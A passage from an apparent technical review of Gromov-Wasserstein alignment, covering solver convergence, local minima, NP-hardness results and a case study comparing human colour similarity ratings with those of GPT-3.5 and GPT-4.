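Small values of ε also cause numerical errors. In the first update from the uniform start, the lowest cost in the three-item example is 0.40. With ε = 0.0005, the largest entry of K is therefore e⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴⁷, while the smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The computer rounds every entry of K to zero, and the scaling then divides by zero. The usual remedy is to do the scaling with logarithms, as Houry and colleagues do in their implementation. This prevents the rounding to zero, but the scaling is still slow when ε is small, because the known bound on the number of Sinkhorn passes contains a term that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

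At the other extreme, a sufficiently large ε makes the whole problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. For squared Euclidean distances, Rioux and colleagues give a precise condition for this and an algorithm that finds the global solution when the condition holds. But this solution may be useless for matching. Houry and colleagues prove that for points spread evenly over two spheres of different dimensions, the uniform plan is the only optimum once ε is large enough. As ε shrinks towards zero, Rioux and colleagues can guarantee only a stationary point, meaning a plan where no small change lowers the objective to first order.

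No single ε suits all data, so *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* tuned ε with GWTune and also varied the starting plan.

### When the updates settle, and how fast

Peyré and colleagues derived their update from gradient descent with a step size of 1/ε. They noted that the convergence theory covers only sufficiently small steps, and that 1/ε is generally too large. In their experiments, the plans always converged. Ten years later, Houry and colleagues published a counterexample, using Euclidean distances raised to the sixth power, in which the algorithm alternates forever between two plans.

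Their *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale* (2026) also identifies a large class of distances for which the 2016 update never increases the entropic objective, provided that Sinkhorn scaling solves each transport problem accurately. These distances are "conditionally of negative type", which means that one can place the items as points in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, so that each dissimilarity equals the squared straight-line distance between its two items' points.

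Ordinary Euclidean distance belongs to the class, and so does cosine distance, which many comparisons with neural networks use. Averaged human ratings may not belong, but a researcher can check whether they do. The person's ratings in the three-item example belong even though they break the triangle inequality, because their square roots (0.45, 0.84 and 1.00) can form a triangle. Histogram matching can change a matrix so that it no longer belongs to the class.

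Houry and colleagues use the same property to speed up the computation. Their solver represents each item by a short list of coordinates, 20 in most of their experiments, and alternates between two tasks. It finds the best linear map from one set of coordinates to the other for the current plan, and then the best plan for that map. Memory grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*², and the time for an update grows with *n*² instead of *n*³. A multiscale version first solves a coarse problem with fewer points and uses the result as its start. They timed the solvers on three-dimensional shapes, using a laptop with a modest graphics card:

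| Points per shape | 2016 algorithm | New solver | Multiscale version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 81 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| 10,000 | 426 s | 21 s | 5 s |
| 25,000 | out of memory | 21 s | 10 s |
| 100,000 | out of memory | 891 s | 196 s |
| 177,000 | out of memory | over an hour | 355 s |

Where both the old and the new solvers finished, they reached nearly the same objective value, so the gain in speed did not come from accepting worse plans. The coordinates are an approximation, but in a test with 2,000 points, 20 coordinates were enough to reduce the error in the objective to about 1%. Similarity studies with 93 or 1,854 items already fit in memory, so the main benefit for them would be more runs in the same time. All these solvers still find only local minima.

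For distances outside the class, Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri (2026), in *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods*, propose a small change to the fourth step. Instead of replacing the old plan completely, their algorithm mixes it with the new one:

$$
\Gamma\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\Gamma+\alpha\,\Gamma^{\text{new}}
$$

Setting α = 1 gives the 2016 algorithm. They prove that, with a small enough α, the updates come arbitrarily close to a stationary point for any distances. More exactly, the smallest squared gap between the old plan and the proposed new one over the first *J* updates shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by *J*. Inexact Sinkhorn scaling adds an error, which more accurate scaling can make as small as desired.

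The α in the proof is too small to use, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. For dissimilarities between 0 and 1 that span the full range, it is ε/8, so with ε = 0.01 each update would move the plan only about a thousandth of the way. Their experiments use larger fixed values, which the theorem does not cover. The hardest test matched a cloud of points to a ring under sixth-power distances, with ten random repetitions and a limit of 300 updates:

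| α | Runs that settled | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 9.4 s |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 4.7 s |
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 7.9 s |
| 1 (2016 algorithm) | 0 of 10 | 15.1 s |

A second method in the same paper follows the true gradient of a reformulated problem. It converged in all ten runs but took 106 seconds on average. On two problems with distances of negative type, the 2016 algorithm converged every time and was the fastest method, taking about half as long as averaging with α = 0.5.

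Marks and colleagues also rebuilt the oscillating example with 15 points on each side. At ε = 0.01, the plans alternated for α = 0.9 and α = 1 but settled for α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. At ε = 0.1, they settled for every α. So the oscillation required both an unsuitable distance and a small ε. If a program reaches its update limit while the plans are still alternating, it returns whichever of the two came last, so a researcher should check that the plan has stopped changing before reading matches from it.

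## Local minima and dependence on the starting plan

A run can settle on a plan that is not the best one. In the three-item example at ε = 0.005, the updates stopped at the plan that swaps A and B, although the correct matching has only one seventh as much mismatch. Such a plan is a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves it but a better plan exists elsewhere. Researchers therefore run the search many times and keep one result. The matching they report depends on how they vary the runs and choose among them.

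### Why several plans can each look best

Suppose each structure has two items at distance 1. A share *t* of each item's weight goes to the item with the same name in the other structure, and the rest goes to the other item. The objective is 2*t*(1 − *t*). It is zero at both *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, because the two items are interchangeable, and it rises to 0.5 for an even split. A convex function never rises above a straight line joining two points on its graph, so this objective is not convex.

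*Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (Kravtsova, 2024) shows that the same is true for any two finite structures. Kravtsova writes the objective as a quadratic form in the cells of the plan, which is convex only if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix always has at least one, because its diagonal entries are all zero (every item is at distance 0 from itself) and some of its other entries are positive. In the two-item example, the negative eigenvalue is −2, and its eigenvector corresponds to moving weight from the crossed assignments to the straight ones.

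The row and column sums allow that move but forbid many others, so a negative eigenvalue alone does not guarantee a permitted direction of downward curvature. For squared differences, such a direction always exists. Subtracting the row and column means from each dissimilarity matrix gives a centred matrix with a negative trace, because the original has a zero diagonal and positive entries off it. Each centred matrix therefore has a negative eigenvalue. If *u* and *v* are eigenvectors for such eigenvalues in the two structures, shifting weight in the pattern *uv*ᵀ leaves all row and column sums unchanged, and the objective curves downwards along it.

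Local minima appear even when only one matching is perfect. Take six hues on a ring, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta, and measure distance in steps around the ring, divided by 3. Then move yellow 0.3 of a step towards green, and let the second structure be an exact copy of the first. The regular ring had twelve matchings that preserved every distance. The displaced yellow leaves only one of them perfect, but the other eleven remain close:

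| Matching | Number of such matchings | GWD objective | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Half-turn, with each hue sent to its opposite | 1 | 0.0044 | 0% |
| Mirror image that keeps red and cyan, or green and magenta | 2 | 0.0044 | 33% |
| Mirror image that keeps no hue | 3 | 0.0044 | 0% |
| Other rotations | 4 | 0.0067 | 0% |
| Mirror image that keeps yellow and blue | 1 | 0.0089 | 33% |

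All twelve are local minima. In the half-turn, for example, red goes to cyan. Given where the other hues go, the cost entry is 0.0067 for sending red to cyan and 0.777 for sending red to red. With a small ε, the next update therefore keeps red matched to cyan, and the other five hues also keep their matches. Only changing all six at once would improve the fit. An equal mix of the half-turn and the correct matching has an objective of 0.198, about 44 times that of the half-turn, so moving gradually along the straight line between them would first make the fit much worse.

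Thus, a run that starts near either the half-turn or the correct matching ends at the one it started near. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a solver may not find the optimum even when it is unique. The table also shows that, among the wrong plans, a lower mismatch does not always mean a higher matching rate. The only wrong plan that matches yellow, the one irregular hue, to itself has the highest mismatch of all twelve.

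### Repeating the search

GWTune uses Optuna, a general parameter-tuning tool, to propose a value of ε for each run. Optuna can draw values at random from a range or use earlier results to propose promising ones. The researcher records the GWD of each run's plan and, after the last run, keeps the plan with the lowest GWD. Oizumi Lab describes tuning ε as essential for finding good local minima.

Repeating a run from the uniform plan at the same ε gives the same result, so only changing ε can give a different result from that start. Random starting plans add variety. One way to make one is to fill a table with random positive numbers, then use Sinkhorn scaling to give it the required row and column sums.

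In a large collection, however, such a table has almost the same effect as the uniform plan, because the random differences average out when the algorithm computes the first costs. Suppose the cells come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each item's distances have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the items' average distances have a standard deviation of 0.05. The randomness then changes the first costs by about 0.001 for 93 items and by 0.00005 for 1,854. The average distances, which are the only information the uniform start uses, contribute about 0.01 in both cases. A random one-to-one matching changes the first costs for 93 items by about 0.017. Two procedures that both use "random starts" can therefore explore very different amounts of the space.

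The number of runs also differs between studies. Takeda and colleagues used 100 runs with different values of ε for the mouse data. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used 200 runs, varying both ε and the starting plan, to compare the colour judgements of groups of people in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. The materials study, *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, used 500 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.1, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

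The number of runs needed depends on how often a run reaches the best plan. If one run in a hundred reaches it, the chance that every run misses it is 37% for 100 independent runs, 13% for 200 and 0.7% for 500. If only one in a thousand does, the chance is still 61% for 500 runs. Fewer of the runs are useful if only part of the ε range works. A logarithmic search from 0.0001 to 0.1 puts a third of its runs in each tenfold interval, so only about 167 of 500 runs fall between 0.01 and 0.1.

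When every run changes both ε and the starting plan, a researcher cannot tell which of them produced a good result. A low GWD at ε = 0.02 may mean that this value suits the data, or that the run started near a good plan. An adaptive sampler can make this worse, because a lucky start will lead it to try later runs near the same ε. The same 200 runs could instead test ten values of ε, each from the same twenty starting plans. The spread of results at each ε would then show how much the start matters, and the spread across values of ε for each start would show how much ε matters.

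### Choosing one run without labels

The materials study selected its plan by the GWD without the entropy term. Including the term would make runs with different ε incomparable. For 93 items, ΣΓ log Γ is −4.5 for any one-to-one plan and −9.1 for the uniform plan. At ε = 0.1, the term would therefore lower the uniform plan's total by 0.91. If that plan's mismatch were 0.18, as on the ring of twelve hues, its total would be −0.73, which is lower than the −0.0005 for a perfect one-to-one matching found at ε = 0.0001.

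Removing the entropy term does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the term has already spread out the plan. In the hue example, suppose a run at a larger ε finds the correct matching but leaves some of each hue's weight on its two neighbours. Once this share is just over 2%, the plan's GWD exceeds 0.0044, the GWD of the sharp half-turn. The selection rule would then choose the half-turn, which has a matching rate of 0%, over a plan with a matching rate of 100%. To guard against this, one can restart the updates from each run's final plan, using the same small ε for every run, and then compare the GWDs.

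### Telling a failed search from a mismatch in geometry

A low matching rate can have two causes. The search may have missed the true correspondence although it fits better than the reported plan, or some other matching may really fit the distances better. When the labels exist, the researcher can distinguish these cases by calculating the GWD of the true correspondence. This needs no optimisation, because the plan is known and the objective reduces to the mean squared difference between corresponding entries:

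$$
\mathrm{GWD}_{\text{true}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{ij}\right)^2
$$

| GWD of the true correspondence | Interpretation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than that of the plan found | The search missed a better plan | Use more or better starts |
| Higher than that of the plan found | Another matching fits the distances better | Examine which items changed places |
| About the same | The distances hardly distinguish the two | Repeat with resampled judgements |

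A run on the hue ring that ends at the half-turn belongs in the first row, because the true correspondence has a GWD of 0 and the half-turn has a GWD of 0.0044. The three items give an example of the second row if the model's distances for ac and bc are exchanged, so that the model places C closer to b than to a. The true correspondence then has a GWD of 0.0311, and swapping A and B reduces it to 0.0044, so more searching cannot make the true correspondence the best plan.

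Readers can sometimes make this check from published statistics. If the off-diagonal entries of both matrices have the same mean and the same standard deviation *s*, as they do after histogram matching, and their Pearson correlation is *r*, then

$$
\mathrm{GWD}_{\text{true}}=\frac{n-1}{n}\,2s^2(1-r).
$$

With 118 items, *s* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.4, this gives 0.048. A search that ended at 0.06 would have failed, whereas one that ended at 0.03 would have found a matching that fits better than the true one.

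The true correspondence is a sharp plan, so it can have a lower GWD than a blurred plan in which every item's largest weight is already on the right partner. Starting an extra run from the true correspondence, at the same ε as the plan found, removes this difference. It also tests whether the true correspondence is stable. If the updates move away from it to a plan with a lower GWD, another plan fits the distances better. If they stay, the true correspondence is a local minimum, but there may be a better plan that neither run has reached. Because this start uses the labels, the researcher can use the run only for diagnosis, not as a candidate for the final result.

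Takeda and colleagues and the 2025 colour study both plot GWD against ε, but these plots show only the plans that the search reached. In the colour study, Kawakita and colleagues also marked each run's matching rate. Runs with a low GWD tended to match more colours, but for the pair of groups in the plot, the selected plan matched only 38% of the 93 colours. Without the GWD of the true correspondence, readers cannot tell from the plot whether a better search would have matched the rest.

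The same question arises more sharply in the mouse data. In LGd, a part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye, Takeda and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between two groups of animals but a matching rate of only 2.8%, close to the chance level of 0.85%. They concluded that structures in LGd are notably less consistent across animals than those in the visual cortex. This is plausible, since the same procedure matched 47% to 100% of the pictures in the cortical areas, but a failed search would produce the same low rate. In the cortical area VISl, the correlations stayed near 0.7 over ten groupings of the mice while the matching rates varied widely, as one would expect if several plans had nearly equal GWDs or if the search succeeded only sometimes. Comparing each result with the true correspondence would distinguish these explanations. The same check would be equally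 useful for vision networks whose lowest-GWD plan matches objects at chance although other runs do better.

### What is proved about hardness

Peyré's 2025 book left open whether the problem is NP-hard when plans may split items. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen settled this in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (October 2026). They proved that computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is NP-hard when the differences between distances are raised to any power *p* ≥ 1, including when they are squared. This holds even when the two structures are graphs with the same number of equally weighted points and distance is the number of links on the shortest path. For whole-number powers, deciding whether the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is below a given value is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

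Their proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into an alignment problem. The puzzle is to decide whether 3*m* whole numbers can be sorted into *m* groups of three with equal sums. Breitung and colleagues turn each number into a chain of that many points in one graph, and each group into a ring in the other graph, with the required sum as its length. They add a hub and a large, tightly connected cluster to both graphs to hold the parts in place. If the puzzle has a solution, three chains fit exactly around each ring and only the ends of the chains cause distortion. If it has none, some chain must be divided between rings, and the distortion is larger even when the plan may split points. A fast exact solver for Gromov-Wasserstein could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

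Many earlier papers had stated that Gromov-Wasserstein is NP-hard without a valid proof. According to Breitung and colleagues, the usual argument was that it is a kind of quadratic assignment problem or non-convex quadratic programme, and that these are NP-hard. But a special case of a hard problem may be easy. For example, finding the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost from a fixed table of costs is also a special case of quadratic assignment, and a computer can do it quickly. A valid proof has to reduce a known hard problem to Gromov-Wasserstein. Several papers cited Kravtsova's note for such a proof, but the proof in an earlier version of the note was wrong, and Kravtsova has removed it. The current version proves only non-convexity.

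*A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, November 2026) gave a simpler proof of NP-hardness for squared differences. Soh compares a ring with an arbitrary network of the same size and chooses the entries of both matrices to be squared straight-line distances between points. The objective then curves downwards or stays flat along every permitted change, so one of its lowest points must be a corner of the set of plans. With equal weights, the corners are exactly the one-to-one matchings. The best matching places as many of the ring's links as possible on links of the network. It can place all of them only if the network contains a closed route that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

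The same argument applies to any two matrices of the negative type described in the previous section, if they have the same number of items and all items are weighted equally. Splitting items cannot lower the GWD for such matrices, so a researcher with a very small set can find the exact answer by trying every one-to-one matching. There are 720 matchings for the six hues and 479 million for twelve items.

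NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular pair of colour structures may still be easy to align, and 200 runs may find its best plan. Breitung and colleagues also leave open whether an algorithm can always find, in reasonable time, a plan whose distance is within some fixed factor of the minimum.

### Global guarantees and better starts

With enough entropy, the starting plan no longer matters. For squared Euclidean distances, the condition that Rioux and colleagues give is

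$$
\varepsilon>16\sqrt{M_4\,M'_4},
$$

where M₄ and M′₄ are the mean fourth powers of the items' distances from the centre of each structure. For items on a circle with diameter 1, both are 0.0625, so ε has to exceed 1. This is ten times the largest value that the materials study tried, and so much entropy can make the plan useless for matching.

Semidefinite relaxation can certify that a plan is the best one for the original objective, without entropy. It replaces each product Γ<sub>ik</sub>Γ<sub>jl</sub> with a separate unknown and requires the table of unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues, as a table of actual products would. The new problem is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and its lowest value can never exceed the GWD. If a valid plan attains this value, that plan is the best. Soh reports that such methods frequently reach the global optimum and certify it, but need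 much more computation than local solvers. This is because the table of unknowns is so large. For 93 colours it has 8,649 rows and as many columns, about 75 million entries, and for the 1,854 THINGS objects it would have 3.4 million rows. Solving the relaxation for a subset of items would still be a useful test of whether repeated local runs find the best plan in similar data.

A method that needs less computation is to compare each item's list of distances. Syrota and colleagues build on a lower bound from Mémoli that describes each item by the distribution of its distances to all the others and matches items with similar distributions. This is a single ordinary transport problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. It succeeds immediately on the hue ring because all six hues have different lists. For example, red's sorted distances in steps are 0, 1, 1.3, 2, 2 and 3, while magenta's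 are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2.3 and 3. But the lists do not record which item lies at which distance, so two items with the same list remain tied even if their neighbours differ. Noise can also hide differences as small as those between red and magenta. The resulting plan may therefore work better as a starting point for the Gromov-Wasserstein updates than as a final answer. It contains more information than the average distances that guide the first update from a uniform start, and like them it needs no labels.

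Each run can also begin with a large ε that is gradually lowered, so that the plan settles the broad arrangement before the details. *Scalable unsupervised alignment of general metric and non-metric structures* (Vedula, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) tested this while matching two kinds of measurement from the same cells. Its solver trains a pair of neural networks to produce the transport costs, and the result depended on the networks' random starting values. Most runs were accurate, but some consistently swapped two cell lines because of a symmetry in the data. Over 20 runs, gradually lowering ε removed almost all of this variation and led to the accurate matching. GWTune uses a different solver, so the size of the benefit may not carry over, but the same schedule is easy to apply to the 2016 algorithm by starting each stage from the plan produced with the previous, larger ε.

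## Colour similarity in people and GPT models

A matching rate between people and a model is hard to interpret without knowing how well people match each other. Kawakita and colleagues measured both for the same 93 colours, in two studies that used the same human ratings but processed them differently.

### Aligning people with people

For *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), the researchers recruited native English speakers online. Participants saw two coloured discs at a time on a grey background for a quarter of a second, then rated how different they were. After removing inattentive participants, the researchers had 426 people with typical colour vision ("colour-neurotypical") and 257 who reported being colour-blind and whose results on an online vision test were consistent with that ("colour-atypical"). Most of the second group probably had some form of red-green deficiency, by far the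 most common kind.

The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs if each colour is also paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled ratings across people. They drew two non-overlapping groups of 128 people at random and took 75 ratings from each person, which gave each group 9,600 ratings, or about 2.2 per pair. If those ratings fell on pairs at random, about one pair in nine would have none. To fill the gaps and reduce noise, the researchers gave each colour a position in a space of up to 20 dimensions, chosen so that the straight-line distances between positions predicted the ratings. These distances became the group's dissimilarity matrix.

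They aligned the two matrices with 200 runs, kept the plan with the lowest GWD, and repeated this procedure for 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives the average share of colours whose correct partner had the largest weight, one of the three largest, or one of the five largest. The correlations come from one example pair of groups in each row, so the table also gives that pair's top-1 rate.

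| Groups compared | Top-1, mean of 20 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Pearson correlation, example pair | Top-1, same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical with neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 | 38% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | 59% |
| Neurotypical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 | 1.1% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | | |

Two neurotypical groups agreed on about 47 of the 93 colours. For another 30, the correct colour ranked second or third, so many of the errors were probably between similar shades.

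The colour-atypical groups matched each other just as well, so their colour structure is consistent within the population. It differs from the structure of neurotypical people and is not simply a noisier version of it. The 20 results for this population are far from independent, because each pair of groups used 256 of the same 257 people. They show how much the result depends on how these people are divided, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would vary with new participants.

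### Why the two populations did not match

Reds and greens are close together in the colour-atypical structure but far apart in the neurotypical one. Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference probably caused the alignment to fail. An example with only four colours can show how this could happen.

Suppose neurotypical people place red and green 1.0 apart, yellow and blue 0.8 apart, and every other pair 0.64 apart. Suppose colour-atypical people place red and green only 0.3 apart and yellow and blue still 0.8 apart, which puts the other pairs 0.43 apart. Rescaling this second set so that its largest distance is 1 gives 0.38 for red–green, 1.00 for yellow–blue and 0.53 for the rest. The correct matching then has a GWD objective of 0.059. Matching red and green to yellow and blue, and yellow and blue to red and green, fits better, with an objective of 0.028, because it aligns the largest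 distances in the two structures, even though it matches every colour wrongly.

The correlation was still 0.66, probably because the real colours also differ in lightness and saturation, which red-green deficiency affects less. The correlation alone would not have predicted the failure, because the researchers obtained matching rates from nearly perfect down to chance in simulations with correlations of about 0.7.

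Differences in the task may have contributed. Neurotypical participants answered on a scale from 0 to 7, while colour-atypical participants used −4 to +4 without zero, and the discs appeared in different places on the screen for the two groups. The effect is probably small, because both scales had eight steps and the same four verbal labels. It affects only the comparison between the populations, but giving everyone the same task would have ruled it out.

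### What group results leave open about individuals

A neurotypical participant rated at most 3.7% of the pairs, far too few to build one person's matrix. The researchers tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, and the matching rate was clearly above chance in every random sample only with groups of 128. They estimate from these trials that aligning two individuals would require more than 4,000 judgements from each, nearly one for every pair. Their session of 324 ratings took about 40 minutes, so 4,000 would take about eight hours.

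In the press release for the study by Kawakita and colleagues, Masafumi Oizumi said that they "could not say anything about individual differences". This matters because people were assigned to groups at random. If one person in ten had an unusual colour structure, random assignment would put about the same share of them in each group. The group averages could then align well even though many pairs of individuals would not. The failure to align the two populations does not have this problem, since those groups were formed after sorting people by colour vision. The researchers plan to collect full sets of ratings from individuals.

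### Aligning people with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.8 between human and GPT similarity ratings of 23 colours. It was unclear how impressive that was, because nobody had checked whether a simple colour formula would do as well. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* later added such formulas to the comparison and extended it to 93 colours.

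The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same verbal labels for the 0-to-7 scale that people had seen. They began the prompt by stating that people had described the colours with hex codes, and they instructed the model to answer with only a number. They collected five complete sets of ratings from each model, more than 21,000 answers per model, and averaged the sets.

A model could compare two hex codes without knowing anything about how colours look. In #FF0000, the code for pure red, the first two characters after the # give the amount of red, the next two green and the last two blue. A model could treat these amounts as coordinates and report the distance between two colours. The first baseline, RGB, is this straight-line distance. The second applies a standard formula, CIEDE2000, to colours in LAB, a colour space designed to follow perceived differences more closely.

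The researchers aligned each of these matrices with the average ratings of all 426 neurotypical people, using 500 runs and again keeping the lowest-GWD plan:

| Aligned with neurotypical people | Spearman correlation | Matching rate | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |

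GPT-4's and LAB's correlations with people differ by only 0.06, but the number of colours they match correctly differs by 81. GPT-3.5 correlates less strongly with people than LAB does, yet it matches more colours correctly. Its transport plan mostly matches colours to themselves or to similar colours, whereas LAB's plan puts little weight on either kind of match.

GPT-3.5's 11 matches are about as many as one would expect from a model with only a coarse idea of colour. English has eleven basic colour terms, such as red, brown and grey. If a model distinguished colours only by these terms, it could not tell apart colours under the same term. Matching those colours one-to-one at random would get one right per term on average, however many colours the term covered. The eleven terms would therefore give an average of 11 matches out of 93, or 11.8%. GPT-3.5 may not have worked from colour names,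 since blurred numerical distances could give a similar score. But GPT-4 must have used much finer information to get 85 matches.

GPT-4's match was also specific to people with typical vision. Its ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of colour-atypical people, but the alignment matched only one colour.

The results support the researchers' conclusion that the GPT ratings do not simply reflect RGB or LAB distances, but they do not show that every formula based on the hex code would fail. GPT-4 and the participants used the same rating scale, which stopped at 7 however different two colours looked, whereas the formulas have no such limit. Histogram matching would remove this difference in scale and might change the best plan. CIEDE2000 is also an awkward choice because colour scientists developed it mainly for small differences, such as those between two batches of paint. LAB's low score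 could also come from a failed search, and computing the GWD of the true correspondence would help to check this.

The researchers also showed colour patches, instead of hex codes, to GPT-4 Vision, a version that accepts images. Its similarity structure again aligned well with that of neurotypical people, though the matching rate was slightly lower than with text.

### Why 91.4% is not better than the human baseline

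GPT-4 matched 91.4% of the colours, and two groups of neurotypical people matched 51% on average. It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4 resembles people more than people resemble each other. The numbers do not support this, because almost every step that produced them was different:

| | People with people | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 128 people, about 2 ratings per pair | 426 people, up to about 16 people per pair |
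| Second matrix | Another 128 people | Five full sets of ratings from one model |
| From ratings to distances | Positions fitted to the ratings | Simple averages |
| Search | 200 runs, ε from 0.02 to 0.2 | 500 runs, ε from 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Reported score | Mean of 20 alignments | One alignment |

Sampling noise is the most obvious problem. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so an average over 16 people is about 2.7 times as precise as one over 2.2 ratings. Fitting positions recovers some of that precision, but the human comparison still uses two noisy matrices. In the GPT-4 comparison, the human matrix is much more precise, and the model's matrix has no variation between people.

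The fitting may also have changed the structure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break the rules of distance. Simple averages keep any violations in the ratings, but fitted positions cannot, because distances between points in space always obey the triangle inequality.

The correlations suggest that the two neurotypical groups in the example are more similar to each other than GPT-4 is to people. The correlation was 0.88 between the two groups and 0.77 between people and GPT-4. This comparison is loose, because one is a Pearson correlation and the other is a Spearman correlation.

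A fair human-human baseline would need no new data. One could split the 426 people into two groups of 213, build both matrices by simple averaging, and align them with the same 500 runs. Aligning each group with GPT-4 in the same way would give comparable scores. If the groups matched each other at 95% and GPT-4 at 85%, GPT-4 would be close to people but not as close as they are to each other. The 91.4% score shows that GPT-4's ratings contain enough detail to identify most of the 93 colours, but without this comparison it can't be used to rank GPT-4 against people.

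The researchers used gpt-4-0314, a version from March 2023, and the GPT-3.5 of the same period. The jump from 11 to 85 colours between them shows that one model's result poorly predicts another's, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. Asanuma and colleagues later applied the method to multimodal models, which take in video or images as well as text, but they studied emotions instead of colours.

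### Ratings and internal representations

Several internal processes could produce GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 might have something like a colour space, in which similar hex codes lead to similar internal vectors. It might translate each code into a description such as "dark bluish green" and compare the descriptions. Or it might estimate what a typical person would answer, which the prompt could encourage by mentioning people at the start.

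*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* presents similarity ratings as a way to explore a language model's representations, as psychologists do with people. It includes a two-dimensional map of colours made from GPT-4's ratings. The colours form a pattern like the human one, although the model has never experienced colour directly. Such a map summarises the ratings well, but the same procedure would produce a map from any table of ratings, even if the model computed each rating separately and stored no such map.

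In the GPT study, Kawakita and colleagues acknowledged this limit and proposed extracting GPT-4's internal vectors for the colours and aligning the distances between them with human ratings, but OpenAI had not made these vectors available when they wrote in January 2024. With a model whose weights are public, researchers can enter each hex code, record the model's vector at every layer, compute a dissimilarity matrix for each layer, and align each matrix with both the human ratings and the model's own. If the model's ratings matched the human ratings but no layer did, the human-like structure would probably arise only when the model compares two colours. If a middle layer matched as well, the model would have organised the colours in a human-like way before being asked to compare them.

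*Alignment and Refinement* reports a related study of 21 neural networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. To see how language affects colour categories, the researchers presented plain patches that differed only in hue and compared the networks' activations at every layer using representational similarity analysis. The same activations would also suit an unsupervised alignment, and comparing the two kinds of network would help to distinguish the effects of learning from images and from language.

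### Text and shared language as explanations

The GPT study attributes the models' ratings to what they learned from large amounts of text or, in GPT-4's case, perhaps from text and images together. Many web pages list hex codes beside colour names, and ordinary writing often compares turquoise with blue and green, or pink with red. A model that combined these two kinds of text could place an unfamiliar code between familiar ones, and so distinguish colours more finely than it could with the basic terms alone.

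People's ratings may also depend partly on words. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements can reflect conceptual knowledge as well as how the colours look. Someone who sees two discs for a quarter of a second may rate them as more similar because they think of both as "green". If so, part of the agreement between the human and GPT-4 similarity matrices would come from a shared vocabulary.

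All participants were native English speakers, and the researchers presume that the models learned mainly from English text. They suggest that this shared background may have contributed to the strong alignment, and cite research on Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue, as evidence that language can affect colour discrimination. One could test this by collecting ratings from Russian speakers and prompting the model in both English and Russian. If vocabulary matters, each group's ratings should match the model's better when the prompt is in that group's language, especially for blues. If neither language gives an advantage, the shared structure more likely comes from something the languages have in common, such as the way human vision limits what people write about colour.

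### Does the same structure mean the same experience?

Kawakita and colleagues ultimately want to compare "qualia", the qualities of conscious experience, such as what it is like to see green. They call the pattern of similarities among these experiences a "qualia structure". They conjecture that people whose structures do not map exactly onto each other must have different experiences, but they do not think a match is enough to show that the experiences are the same.

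They use language models as an example of why a match is not sufficient. GPT-4's colour structure aligns with human colour structure, but they do not claim that such models are conscious or have human colour experiences, because structure alone cannot support that claim.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen uses the same example to argue against this group's research. He describes the group's hypothesis as claiming that the same structure means identical experiences and that different structures mean different experiences. He objects to the first claim on the grounds that language models can produce colour similarities like ours, but it does not follow that they experience anything. He also uses the thought experiment of "philosophical zombies", beings who behave exactly as people do, and so would give the same ratings, but have no inner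 life.

Allen's objection is sound, but the 2025 study does not make the inference he criticises. His objection applies better to the press coverage he quotes, in which *New Scientist* called the work the strongest evidence yet that people share the same subjective experiences of colour. He and the researchers agree about language models.

The harder case is Locke's, in which a tomato looks to one person as grass looks to another, and vice versa. Ratings could reveal such an inversion only if exchanging red and green changed some of the similarities, for example because the reds have more close neighbours than the greens. The inverted person would then rate colours differently from other people, and a good alignment should match the colour that person sees in a tomato with the colour everyone else sees in grass.

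The existing results do not rule out even the detectable kind of inversion. If some participants had inverted experiences, random assignment would have spread them across both groups, so finding them would require aligning individuals with each other.

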